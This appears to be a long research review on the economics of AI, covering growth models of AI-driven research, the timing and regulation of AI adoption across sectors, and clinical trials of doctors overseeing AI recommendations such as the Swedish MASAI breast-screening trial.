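The difference comes largely from treating research as a network of separate fields. Better software can help engineers design chips, and better chips give software researchers more computing power. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), they found that a growth singularity remains possible despite bottlenecks if the automation of tasks advances fast enough. In such a network, a small amount of automation outside software can matter more than its size suggests, because it strengthens every feedback loop that passes through those other fields.

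A stripped-down version of the loop shows what full automation changes. Let A be the quality of AI software and R the amount of research effort, and suppose that

growth rate of A = c × R / A^β

where c is a constant and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find. If a fixed number of people do the research, R is constant, and progress slows as A rises. If AI does all the research, R grows in proportion to A, and the growth rate becomes c × A^(1−β). With β below 1, every improvement speeds up the next. With β above 1, progress still slows down, however many AI researchers there are. Davidson and his co-authors' model is far richer than this, but it also turns on a contest between feedback and diminishing returns.

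The six-year figure applies only once a particular part of the economy has been automated, with no date given for when that will happen. Jones and Tonetti, by contrast, try to derive the pace of automation from history. The two papers therefore contradict each other less than their headlines suggest.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) discusses human labour, computing power and data as possible weak links in AI research itself. If AI agents can write code but cannot choose which experiments to run, human researchers still limit progress. If the agents can do both, a shortage of chips may still delay their experiments. How much that matters depends on how easily clever research can replace computing power. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reports estimates ranging from no substitution to easy substitution, which leaves room for both a rapid intelligence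 explosion and a stall.

### Slow growth does not mean slow AI

Hospitals, courts and audit firms are not among the weak links in AI research, so slow sectors like these can limit GDP without limiting AI development. The risk of losing control of very capable systems depends mostly on AI development.

In Jones and Tonetti's example, software is about 2 per cent of GDP, so infinitely productive software would make the country at most about 2 per cent richer. Yet an AI system that could write any program instantly would transform cyberattacks and AI research at once. Economic growth might still look ordinary that year, so slow growth is poor evidence that dangerous capabilities are far away.

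Slow sectors could still delay AI indirectly by reducing the money available to develop it. Developers buy chips partly with revenue and partly with money from investors, who expect revenue later. If health care and law never let AI do more than draft letters, those markets will be worth less. But software companies, banks and other willing customers might bring in enough money to pay for the chips anyway. The growth models here do not show how much AI companies depend on slow sectors for income, so a delay of this kind is plausible but its size is unknown.

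The physical inputs to AI look like more direct bottlenecks. Bayesian Investor expects the weak links after 2030 to be inputs such as energy, and according to McDowell (2026), Jones told an interviewer that land and natural resources could also be weak links. Some of the work of supplying these inputs requires a licence, usually including the wiring of data centres, so electricians may influence the pace of AI more than surgeons do. A court could also order a company to stop training a model, but that would be a deliberate intervention, and it would be just as effective if courts had already adopted AI.

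### Why the harms may come first

Jones used to find the slow simulations comforting. He reasoned that if weak links delay the benefits of AI by decades, they should also delay its dangers, giving society time to adapt. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026) instead argues that weak links slow the benefits but may speed up the risks. Making a chain stronger requires strengthening nearly every link, but breaking a single link makes it useless. An AI system that is superhuman only at software could let someone attack the financial system or a virology lab long before AI can do the rest of the economy's work. Jones told his interviewer that he was probably more worried than a year earlier.

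The formula from the worked example supports him. An essential sector, such as electricity or payments, might account for 5 per cent of spending. With σ still at 0.5, a tenfold rise in the sector's output raises total output by less than 5 per cent, while a fall to a tenth reduces total output by 31 per cent. The imbalance is greater when σ is lower. It is also greater over short periods, because people take time to find substitutes. A hospital can install generators over a few years, but not within hours of a grid failure.

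The argument is strongest for networks that many other sectors need every day and that attackers can reach through a computer. But banks keep backups, engineers can restart power stations, and an attack that disrupts services for a week does not lower output for a year. Defenders can also use AI to find weaknesses before attackers do. The argument fits an engineered pathogen only loosely, since a pathogen would harm people directly instead of breaking a link in production.

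Jones estimates how much spending a 1 per cent risk of death would justify. American regulators commonly value preventing one death at about $10 million, so avoiding that risk is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. Spread over two decades, that amount would justify spending about 5 per cent of GDP a year. Jones admits that this leaves out how effectively the spending would reduce the risk, which could change the answer completely. He thinks a third of 1 per cent of GDP, or about $100 billion a year, is easy to justify.

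If Jones is right, a society's professions could benefit little from AI for decades while remaining exposed to its misuse. For example, a medical board that keeps AI from prescribing delays some of the benefits but does nothing to protect a hospital's records from an attacker who uses AI.

### Whether licensed work is a true weak link

Jones and Tonetti's examples of tasks that people may keep for decades include calming a patient with dementia at night, rewiring a building, running a kindergarten class and negotiating a delicate deal. Most of these are hard to automate because they depend on manual work, trust or human company. Some may require a licence, but that is not what makes them hard. By contrast, software can already handle much of the work of renewing a prescription, but the law requires a person in the process. Weak links that exist only because of a rule are a different sort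 of obstacle, because they could disappear as soon as the rule does.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) cites the economist Pascual Restrepo's definition of a bottleneck as a task whose supply must expand for growth to continue, because its value would otherwise rise without limit. Audit does not seem to meet this definition. A listed company needs one opinion on its accounts each year whether it sells a million phones or ten million, so auditors could sign the same number of opinions in a much larger economy. Their work would grow with the number and complexity of companies, but software can do much of the checking.

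Courts are a closer case, because more business brings more disputes. But contracts can send disputes to private arbitration, and most claims settle without a judge. Medicine passes the test most clearly, since richer people usually want more health care and other goods can't replace a hip operation. Even in medicine, the scarce input is mostly skilled people's time and only partly their signatures.

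How much a slow sector holds back growth also depends on its size. Suppose law and audit together made up 2 per cent of spending and became no more productive while everything else became ten times as productive. With σ = 0.5, total output would rise about 8.5-fold instead of tenfold. Small sectors seriously slow growth only after the rest of the economy has improved enormously. Health care, at nearly a fifth of American GDP, would start to slow it much sooner.

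*Some Simple Economics of AGI* makes the best case for treating required human signatures as a real constraint on growth. It argues that checking AI's work is the final weak link, because if machines do 99 per cent of the work and people must still verify the result, that last 1 per cent holds back the whole. This is true if each decision takes a fixed amount of human attention to check. But a doctor can approve two hundred prescription renewals in ten minutes by checking each one less carefully, which is less safe. Checking is therefore a bottleneck only to the extent that people do it properly, and a profession can stop being a weak link without any change in the law.

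Some licensed work can also be done elsewhere. A hospital can send a scan overnight to a radiologist in another time zone, and a law firm can have documents reviewed abroad. But the final step, such as writing a prescription, usually still requires someone with a local licence, as it does when clients turn to chatbots. American states generally require a doctor to be licensed where the patient is, so a prescriber in a permissive state cannot serve the whole country on that state's licence alone.

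In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would soon read scans better. Ten years later, there are more radiologists and they earn more. Jones attributes this to weak links. Reading scans is only one of radiologists' tasks, and doing it faster made their other tasks more valuable. He expects pay to fall only when AI can do every task in a job, and gives Uber drivers as the example.

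The position of the human steps in a process also matters. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) found in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* that the steps AI performs tend to occur in unbroken chains, and that a job uses less AI when the steps suited to it are scattered. In a prescription renewal, for example, software might read the record, a doctor approve the drug, software set the dose and the doctor sign. The interruptions may take more time than the decisions themselves. If the clinic moved both approvals to the end, the software could complete all its steps without interruption, and the doctor would still provide the signature the law requires.

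Such changes may come suddenly. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, show in theory that automating one task changes the gain from automating the others, so a firm may gain most by automating several at once, even when AI improves smoothly. A clinic might keep a doctor at every step of a renewal for years, because automating one step saves little, and then automate the entire process in a single reorganisation. Adoption would then look late and abrupt even though regulations and insurance payments had not changed.

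## Models of safe timing: which sectors should adopt last

In economic models of AI risk, the sectors that should adopt last are those where failure would do society the most harm and be hardest to undo. These are not necessarily the licensed professions. Firms mainly avoid harm they would have to pay for, so a profession with strict liability may wait decades while a lightly regulated industry that could do more damage adopts first. Economists also disagree about whether waiting makes anyone safer, since some harms may be discovered only once people use the technology.

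### A threshold for each sector

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, modelled an economy of many sectors that all start with an old, safe technology. Each can switch to a new one that improves faster, but nobody knows in advance whether the new technology will turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If it does, every sector using it does damage each year until it switches back, and some sectors cannot. In one of their examples, schools may be unable to remove chatbots once pupils rely on them, even if the chatbots turn out to harm learning. Damage also grows in proportion to the technology's power; for example, a system that writes more convincing text can write more convincing disinformation.

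To find the best path, economists imagine a planner who weighs everyone's gains and losses. The planner starts with a believed chance μ that a disaster is coming, and lowers it as time passes without one:

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)

Here λ is the yearly rate at which a disaster would arrive if one were coming. With λ = 0.1, the average wait would be ten years, so ten years without a disaster is some evidence that none is coming, but not proof. Someone who initially believed there was a 50 per cent chance that one was coming would lower that to 25 per cent after 11 years without a disaster, and to 10 per cent after 22.

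A sector that adopts gets extra output straight away. Against that, it runs a yearly risk of μλη that the disaster strikes and it cannot switch back, where η is the chance of getting stuck. A stuck sector loses the old technology's output for good and goes on doing damage. The planner should therefore let a sector adopt only if its damage, δ, is below a threshold L. Rearranged, equation (7) of the 2023 paper is

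L = α + (ρ − gN) × [(α − r)/(μλη) − r/(ρ − gO)]

where α is how well the new technology suits the sector, r is the old technology's quality as a fraction of the new one's, gN and gO are the growth rates of the new and old technologies, and ρ is the rate at which people discount the future.

Suppose the new technology is twice as good as the old one (r = 0.5) and suits every sector equally (α = 1). It improves by 4 per cent a year and the old one by 2 per cent, and people discount the future at 5 per cent. Half of the sectors that adopt would get stuck (η = 0.5), and λ is 0.1 as before. At a believed chance of 50 per cent, the yearly risk is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 2.5 per cent, and the threshold is 1 + 0.01 × (0.5/0.025 − 0.5/0.03), or about 1.03. A sector should adopt only if its yearly damage after a disaster would be less than 1.03 times its output. If damages are spread evenly between 1 and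 3 times output, about 2 per cent of sectors meet that condition.

| Believed chance of disaster | Years without a disaster | Damage threshold | Sectors that should adopt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1.03 | 2% |
| 25% | 11 | 1.23 | 12% |
| 10% | 22 | 1.83 | 42% |
| 5% | 29 | 2.83 | 92% |

In the table, the new technology is always exactly twice as good as the old one. If the gap instead widened at the assumed growth rates, adoption after 22 years should be about 62 per cent.

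The best path is gradual because a disaster would leave half of the adopting sectors stuck, and starting with the least dangerous sectors limits the damage while the planner's confidence grows. Adoption accelerates because the expected loss is proportional to μ, the believed chance of a disaster. Each halving of μ more than doubles the amount by which a sector's damage may exceed its output. Acemoglu and Lensman's published 2024 version describes the path as "typically" accelerating. Their online appendix gives an exception where sectors differ in how useful the technology is instead of how dangerous it is, and adoption can slow down towards the end.

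A careful planner might choose a long wait followed by a steep rise in adoption, so this pattern is not in itself a sign of failure. It should be judged by what causes the rise, which is accumulated evidence of safety in the model but was a higher Medicare fee in the case of mammography software.

In their example, Acemoglu and Lensman assume a 20 per cent chance of disaster, double the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts. They also assume that damages range from one to five times output and that the average wait for a disaster is 20 years. Full adoption should then take about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6 per cent a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8 per cent. These dates depend heavily on guesses, and they call for much better measurement of costs and benefits. The order of sectors is more useful than the dates, because it depends mainly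 on which sectors could do more harm and recover less easily.

### Why faster progress can call for slower adoption

In this model, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly, because the damage grows with the technology. A sector that gets stuck does harm every year from then on, and the present value of that harm is proportional to 1/(ρ − gN). Raising gN from 4 to 4.5 per cent in the example doubles that value. At a believed chance of 10 per cent, the threshold then falls from 1.83 to 1.42, and the share of sectors that should adopt falls from 42 to 21 per cent. A short delay also sacrifices relatively little when most of the technology's benefits lie far in the future.

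Faster growth also widens the new technology's lead, which favours adoption and can outweigh the case for caution in the early years. The result also depends on damage growing with capability. When Acemoglu and Lensman hold each sector's damage constant in their online appendix, faster progress speeds up the best adoption path. The same happens in sectors where damage would be smaller than output.

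They think growing damage fits most fears about generative AI better, and they are probably right about cyberattacks and disinformation. It fits routine medicine less well. Wrongly renewing a blood thinner can kill a patient however good the software is, and better software should make the mistake less often. For prescription renewals, faster progress is more likely to be a reason to adopt sooner.

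The model also breaks down at very high growth rates. It works only if people discount the future faster than the new technology improves, since otherwise future benefits add up to infinity. With a discount rate of 4 or 5 per cent, it cannot describe the 10 per cent annual growth that appears in some growth models.

Firms may have a separate reason to hold back when technology improves quickly, even if nobody else is at risk. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models a firm that chooses between full deployment, a limited pilot and waiting. Faster progress can justify delaying a commitment that would be costly to reverse, because a better system is coming. But it can also raise the value of a pilot, which builds knowledge the firm will need whichever system it eventually buys. A hospital with many small AI trials and no hospital-wide system may therefore be acting rationally.

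### Private and social damage

A planner counts all the damage a sector would do, while a firm counts only its private damage, γ, the part it would bear itself. The firm adopts when γ is below the same threshold. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of a social media company that profits from AI-written disinformation while democracy suffers. If the sectors that could do the most social damage have the least private damage, firms adopt in the reverse of the order a planner would choose.

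Three invented sectors show how far apart adoption dates can be. They use the numbers from the earlier example and start from a believed chance of 50 per cent.

| Invented sector | Damage to society | Damage to the firm | Best time to adopt | When firms adopt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profession that pays for all the harm it does | 1.5 | 1.5 | Year 17 | Year 17 |
| Online platform that pays for about a third | 2.8 | 1.02 | Year 29 | At once |
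| Profession that pays for more than the harm it does | 1.2 | 1.8 | Year 10 | Year 22 |

The profession that pays for all its harm adopts 17 years after the platform, even though it could do only about half as much damage. The profession's timing is right, but the platform needs restraining. Acemoglu and Lensman do not apply their model to licensed professions, but malpractice suits and disciplinary boards similarly make professionals bear more of the harm they cause. Professions with heavy liability may therefore adopt late even where they could do only modest damage to society.

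The profession in the last row is outside their model, because they assume that private damage never exceeds social damage and that a firm keeps everything it produces as profit. Under those assumptions, no profession can adopt too slowly. But a doctor who bears most of the damage from an AI error and gets little of the benefit will wait too long. Critics of licensing essentially believe that medicine and law are in the last row, while its defenders believe they are in the first. Nobody has measured private and social damage by sector well enough to show which side is right.

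If an AI company lost control of a system, most of the harm could fall on other people. Under the threshold, letting AI run AI research is therefore a stronger candidate for late adoption than letting it renew blood-pressure prescriptions.

In the model, liability can make a sector adopt late, but a sector also waits if the new technology would do the sector's work no better than the old one. The second reason is more likely for builders and hauliers.

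### Reversibility and the choice of task

The threshold depends on the believed chance of disaster, μ, and the chance of getting stuck, η, only through their product. Cutting η from 50 to 10 per cent therefore raises the threshold from 1.03 to 1.83, exactly as much as 22 years without a disaster would. A hospital could lower η by keeping enough staff who can do the work without AI, or by signing contracts that let it leave a supplier quickly. These measures cost money every year, but the hospital may lose less by paying for them than by waiting decades for adoption to become safe.

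This also suggests that whole sectors are the wrong unit for deciding when to adopt AI. In the model, a sector either uses the technology or does not, whereas a hospital can use AI to draft letters long before it lets AI prescribe. If the drafting tool proves harmful, doctors can go back to writing letters the same day, but reversing automatic prescription renewals could take years if clinics have laid off their prescribers. Many sectors should probably leave certain kinds of delegated authority until last, such as control of a power grid, while most advisory uses in the same organisations could start early.

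### When waiting reveals nothing

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, confidence grows at the same rate whether every sector uses the technology or none does. They adopt this assumption for simplicity and argue that people can recognise many misuses before use is widespread. That is plausible for cyberattacks, which researchers can study in a test network, but much less so for medicine, where people learned hardly anything from years of little use about how mammography software performed in ordinary clinics.

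Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, makes the opposite assumption. His model has two periods. In the first, a share x of the economy adopts AI. Each unit of adoption brings a benefit b, and if AI is harmful it also does damage d, which is larger than b. The chance of discovering the harm before the second period is x. If no harm appears, the believed chance that AI is harmful becomes

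μ(1 − x) / [μ(1 − x) + 1 − μ]

When nobody adopts, x is zero and this equals μ. A ban could last 20 years and leave the regulator exactly as uncertain as at the start.

Suppose b is 1, d is 2.5, the chance of harm is 50 per cent, and people value the second period at 90 per cent of the first. Full adoption loses 0.25 on average in the first period (1 − 0.5 × 2.5), so a planner who could learn nothing should refuse. But full adoption also reveals whether AI is safe. Half the time it is, and it brings a benefit of 1 in the second period. Otherwise the planner switches it off. The expected second-period benefit is worth 0.5 × 0.9, or 0.45, which turns the loss into a gain of 0.20. With these numbers, the planner should adopt everywhere if she believes the chance of harm is below about 56 per cent, compared with 40 per cent if she could learn nothing.

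All this assumes that the planner can switch AI off. If adoption is permanent, Gans finds that learning makes optimists more cautious and can make pessimists bolder. With the same benefit and damage as before, a planner who puts the chance of harm at 30 per cent should start with about 81 per cent of the economy instead of all of it. One who puts it at 42 per cent should start with about 46 per cent instead of none. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary on the website of the journal Economic Policy, describes his result as turning the precautionary argument "on its head". That is fair for reversible uses but goes too far for permanent ones.

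Whether a sector can reverse adoption depends partly on politics. Clinics could have dropped mammography software when unfavorable evidence emerged, but Medicare kept paying for it. Learning from use helps only if someone records the results and has the power to act on them.

Waiting is still informative when laboratory tests predict how a system will behave in use. Gans calls this "lab learning" and points to drug trials and building codes, where regulators already rely on testing before release. Tests predict less where people change their behaviour in response to AI. They can show that a prescription-renewal system chooses the right drug, but not whether its patients will stop seeing a doctor over the next five years.

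A late sector can also learn from others' use of AI, which gives each regulator a reason to let someone else go first. If Utah's trial of automatic renewals goes badly, Utah's patients suffer, while every other state learns the result without putting its own patients at risk. Gans notes that such spillovers usually lead to too little experimentation. The spillovers between sectors are also limited, because ten years of AI in software companies would reveal little about drug interactions.

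Both models treat a lack of bad news as evidence of safety, which can mislead when harms are rare and extreme. In *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), Koh and Sanguanmoo study regulators who know less than the firms they regulate. Their examples include pandemics caused by biotechnology and market crashes caused by new financial products. Years without a disaster make firms steadily more optimistic, and in the worst case for society, that optimism is just strong enough for them to keep expanding. Hard limits protect against such weak optimism.

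### Taxes, bans and trials

Acemoglu and Lensman rank a separate tax on each sector highest, because it can reproduce the best path exactly. The yearly tax equals the expected damage that the sector's firms would not bear themselves:

tax = μλη × (δ − γ)/(ρ − gN) × QN

where QN is the new technology's quality, which in the example equals the sector's yearly output. At a believed chance of 50 per cent, the online platform would owe about 4.5 times its output, which amounts to a ban. At 10 per cent it would owe 0.9 times its output. The profession that pays for all its harm would owe nothing. For the profession that pays too much, the formula gives a negative tax, in other words a subsidy, and a partial shield from liability could have a similar effect.

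A regulator would need to know the damage in every sector to set these taxes. A single tax on all AI use is simpler, but it can only delay firms without changing the order in which they adopt. The result is worst when the most dangerous sectors have the least private damage. The best single tax then stops every sector from adopting until a certain date and lets them all adopt at once. In the example, where damages average twice output, that would happen after about 24 years. A government trying to be careful could therefore cause late, abrupt adoption across the whole economy.

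A temporary ban on adoption in the most dangerous sectors can change the order in which sectors adopt. Acemoglu and Lensman call this a regulatory sandbox, although it differs greatly from Utah's supervised trials. Their version lets low-damage sectors adopt and keeps the others out until a set date. They prove that some ban of this kind always improves on doing nothing if firms bear less than the full damage, and that combining it with a single tax is generally better than using either alone. But the proof assumes that regulators become more reassured simply as time passes. Under Gans's assumption, the regulator would lift the ban knowing no more about the banned sectors than when it began.

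Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) argue in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* that taxes cannot achieve the best outcome when developers and regulators disagree about the risks and the regulator cannot observe what developers believe. In their model, the regulator can achieve it by first deciding whether to release a system immediately or test it in a sandbox, then using the test results to decide whether to release or withdraw it. In practice, the trial must be large enough to reveal rare harms.

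*Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) finds that making firms pay for harm after it happens often works better than imposing restrictions in advance. Firms that expect to pay have a reason to consider possible harm when they choose a technology, and can respond as evidence arrives. A ban may also stop research that would have improved a harmful technology enough for its benefits to outweigh its harm. Full liability makes private damage equal to social damage in the threshold, which would bring the online platform into line with the profession that pays for all its harm, without slowing that profession further. Liability works less well for catastrophes, because a company cannot pay for harm that exceeds everything it owns. Acemoglu and Lensman also doubt that charges imposed after a disaster would be credible, because firms that can switch back will already have done so by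 then.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, combine learning from use with learning from the passage of time. Some side effects appear only after enough people have used a technology for long enough, so neither a ban nor a rapid rollout would reveal them early. The paper proposes an adaptive speed limit. In each period, the regulator caps use at the level she would choose herself, given what she knows, and she raises or holds the cap as evidence arrives. When firms expand more slowly than the cap allows, it is often because they have seen something worrying that she hasn't.

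Under their assumptions, this policy gives the best guaranteed result whatever the firms privately know, and the regulator never has a reason to abandon it later. Utah's phased pilots resemble it, since each company must meet conditions before doctors check fewer of its prescriptions. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be and who should set them. A speed limit could hold back the online platform, but it would not help patients of a profession that adopts 12 years too late, because it restrains only those who want to go faster.

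## Trials of human oversight: whether professionals can still check the AI

In most licensed work, a human still makes the final decision on an AI system's recommendations, but trials suggest that this safeguard is weaker than it sounds. Doctors often follow wrong AI advice, and one study suggests that they may get worse at working without AI once they are used to it. But in the largest randomised trial, in Swedish breast screening, radiologists working with AI found more cancers than those without it and had far less scan reading to do.

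### Three conditions for oversight

Slow sectors preserve oversight only if three conditions hold. The AI's output must have no effect until a human accepts it. That person must be able to detect the AI's errors. She or a colleague must also be able to do the work if the AI becomes unavailable.

Suppose software prepares blood thinner renewals for a doctor to approve. She has final authority if the pharmacy cannot dispense the drug without her approval. To detect errors, such as the software overlooking a patient's failing kidneys, she needs knowledge, access to laboratory results and enough time. She must also be able to work through the queue herself if the supplier goes bankrupt or hackers shut the system down.

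The law can easily guarantee only the first condition. A statute can require a signature and a board can check for it, but the signature does not show whether the doctor read the case. A doctor can also meet one of the other two conditions without meeting both. A radiologist who reads scans well alone may still follow a wrong prompt, and a doctor who spots a wrong dose on a list may be slow to work out the right one.

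### What doctors do with wrong advice

Failures of the second condition often come from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own judgement or the evidence should overrule it. The most direct way to measure it is to give doctors wrong advice on purpose. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, in which 44 doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half had access to the unaltered recommendations, and the other half to a version in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six cases.

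Doctors given the unaltered advice averaged 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the altered advice averaged 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of about 8 to 20 points. If all the harm fell on the three altered cases, the doctors lost an average of about 28 points on each.

In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) points out that the trial had no untrained doctors for comparison, so we can't tell whether the training helped. It also had no group working without AI, so we don't know whether a faulty assistant is worse than none. And a real model would not be wrong in half of all cases. The trial is good evidence that trained doctors miss many planted errors, but it doesn't estimate how many patients would be harmed in practice.

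Experience gives professionals some protection against wrong AI suggestions. Sánchez describes an earlier experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 per cent when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80 per cent and 20 per cent correctly.

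A smaller study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, found a sharper divide between inexperienced and very experienced doctors when AI marked a harmless feature as a possible aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in an artery. Inexperienced readers called 63 per cent of these scans unremarkable without AI and only 23 per cent with it. Very experienced readers called 63 per cent unremarkable both times. Each figure is based on only 30 readings, but the pattern fits *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a 2026 review in which experts and more self-confident users were less likely to follow wrong advice.

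An AI can mislead professionals by missing a problem as well as by raising a false alarm. In another study that Sánchez reviews, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service (NHS) examined 60 sets of images with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71 per cent without AI to 39 per cent with it. They apparently took the lack of a mark as a sign that the breast was healthy. The test set contained far more AI errors than readers would meet in a normal day's work, so the drop may not be as large in clinics.

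Doctors may also make the same mistakes as the AI without being influenced by it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) studied 13 Spanish family doctors in 260 consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant ran during every consultation, but showed the doctor its possible diagnoses in only some of them. When its leading suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it 56 per cent of the time if the doctor could see it and 39 per cent if not.

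The difference of 17 points could be due to chance, but the 39 per cent still means that doctors and AI often find the same cases hard. A human check is least useful on those cases, even if the doctor ignores the AI. The assistant still helped overall. Doctors had the right diagnosis among their top three in 75 per cent of consultations with it and 62 per cent without it. One of the researchers' listed affiliations is the company that makes the assistant. The doctors without it also could not look anything up, although they could in a real clinic.

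Distrusting AI may not be enough to protect doctors from its mistakes. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* found that an incorrect AI classification of patients influenced most doctors' treatment decisions, regardless of their attitude to AI or how reliable they believed the system was. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same mistaken advice harmed doctors' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from AI or from a human expert. But a faulty model can mislead more doctors than a mistaken consultant can, because its errors can reach every hospital that uses it rather than a single department.

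### Checks that catch errors and checks that reject right answers

Oversight worked better in a trial with cardiologists. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* tested AMIE, a Google medical model, with general cardiologists overseeing it. The cardiologists reported clinically significant invented content in 6.5 per cent of its responses. They usually identified the inventions, and their assessments contained fewer errors overall than those made without AI. But many of the inventions were mild, such as assuming a patient's sex. The 6.5 per cent also comes from the cardiologists' own reports, so it may leave out inventions they missed.

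A checker can also fail by rejecting correct advice. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* studied examiners looking for early cancer in Barrett's oesophagus, a precancerous condition of the gullet. In 16 per cent of cases they disregarded a correct AI suggestion and got the diagnosis wrong. The same thing may have happened in a randomised trial, reviewed by Sánchez, of 50 American doctors working on difficult written cases. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76 per cent, those without it 74 per cent, and GPT-4 alone 92 per cent. The researchers suggested that doctors might have written poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but the trial did not test either explanation. GPT-4 is now an old model, but a better one would not automatically close the gap between doctors using the AI and the AI alone.

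British breast screening shows both kinds of mistake most clearly. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's AI in place of the second human reader, using past mammograms from 45,602 women at two London centres. If the AI and the first reader disagreed about recalling a woman for tests, a pair of readers decided. One centre also reviewed cases in which the AI and the first reader agreed on a recall.

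The pairs removed most of the false alarms. The share of healthy women correctly cleared rose from 88.2 per cent before their review to 96.8 per cent after it, which would have spared about 3,900 women an unnecessary recall. But the pairs also overruled the AI on 93 women with cancer, most of whom were diagnosed only later. The first reader or the AI had flagged 32.4 per cent of interval cancers, which appear between screening rounds, but only 8.8 per cent were still flagged after the review.

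The pairs often had a reason to overrule the AI. Of the 84 overruled cancers whose location was known, the AI had marked the wrong place in 36. It had correctly flagged the woman, but a reader checking the marked area would have found no cancer there. The final results were about as good as those of two human readers, with an estimated 40 per cent less reading time. The human check prevented much needless worry but gave up most of the AI's chance to find cancers early.

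According to Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, doctors deferred more to AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own judgement. Mock jurors were also more lenient towards a radiologist who dismissed a correct AI warning when the radiologist had read the scan first. But reading the scan first takes up the time that hospitals hope to save.

### The Swedish screening trial

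The best evidence that people and AI can safely share a task comes from MASAI, a randomised trial of breast screening in Sweden. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is usual in Europe. In the other group, AI scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read the low-risk mammograms and two read the high-risk ones. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90 per cent of the mammograms in the AI group went to a single radiologist.

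Radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the control group, and had 44 per cent less reading to do. The main test was how many cancers appeared in the two years after a clear result. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues later reported 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group.

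ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) presents this as a 12 per cent reduction, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. The data are compatible with anything from 35 per cent fewer interval cancers to 18 per cent more. The trial's aim was to rule out an increase of 20 per cent, and it narrowly did so. The improvement in sensitivity is firmer. Screening caught 80.5 per cent of cancers in the AI group and 73.8 per cent in the control group, and both groups had the same specificity.

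Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. So most of the extra cancers probably would not have surfaced within two years. Some may have been dangerous tumours that doctors caught early, and others might never have caused harm. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or unnecessary treatment.

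MASAI meets the first condition, because a radiologist read every mammogram. Radiologists also kept practising their own reading all day, which should help preserve their skill. But the trial tested radiologists and AI as a team and had no group in which AI worked alone, so its results don't show how many of the AI's mistakes the radiologists corrected. Another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, did test AI alone. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that one radiologist with AI found 4 per cent more cancers than two radiologists, while AI alone found 2 per cent fewer, which was close enough to count as no worse.

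MASAI also reduced human checking, since most mammograms had one human reader instead of two. The results support using fewer radiologists per scan, and Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that many Swedish regions have started to do so. Gommers told ecancer that the results do not support replacing professionals with AI. The radiologists in the trial were moderately to highly experienced, and all four sites used the same AI system, so a hospital with junior staff and another product might not get the same results.

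### Working without the AI

The third condition fails if AI leads to deskilling, the loss of the ability to do a task unaided. The main study is from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. The centres used AI on some days and not others, so the researchers could compare unaided examinations from before and after the doctors had got used to it.

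The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience. In the three months before AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients. In the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4 per cent of the 648 patients they examined without AI. The drop of 6 percentage points has a confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

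The study was not randomised, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists and total examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggests in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that tiredness or time pressure could have lowered detection. He also doubts that doctors with decades of practice could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead.

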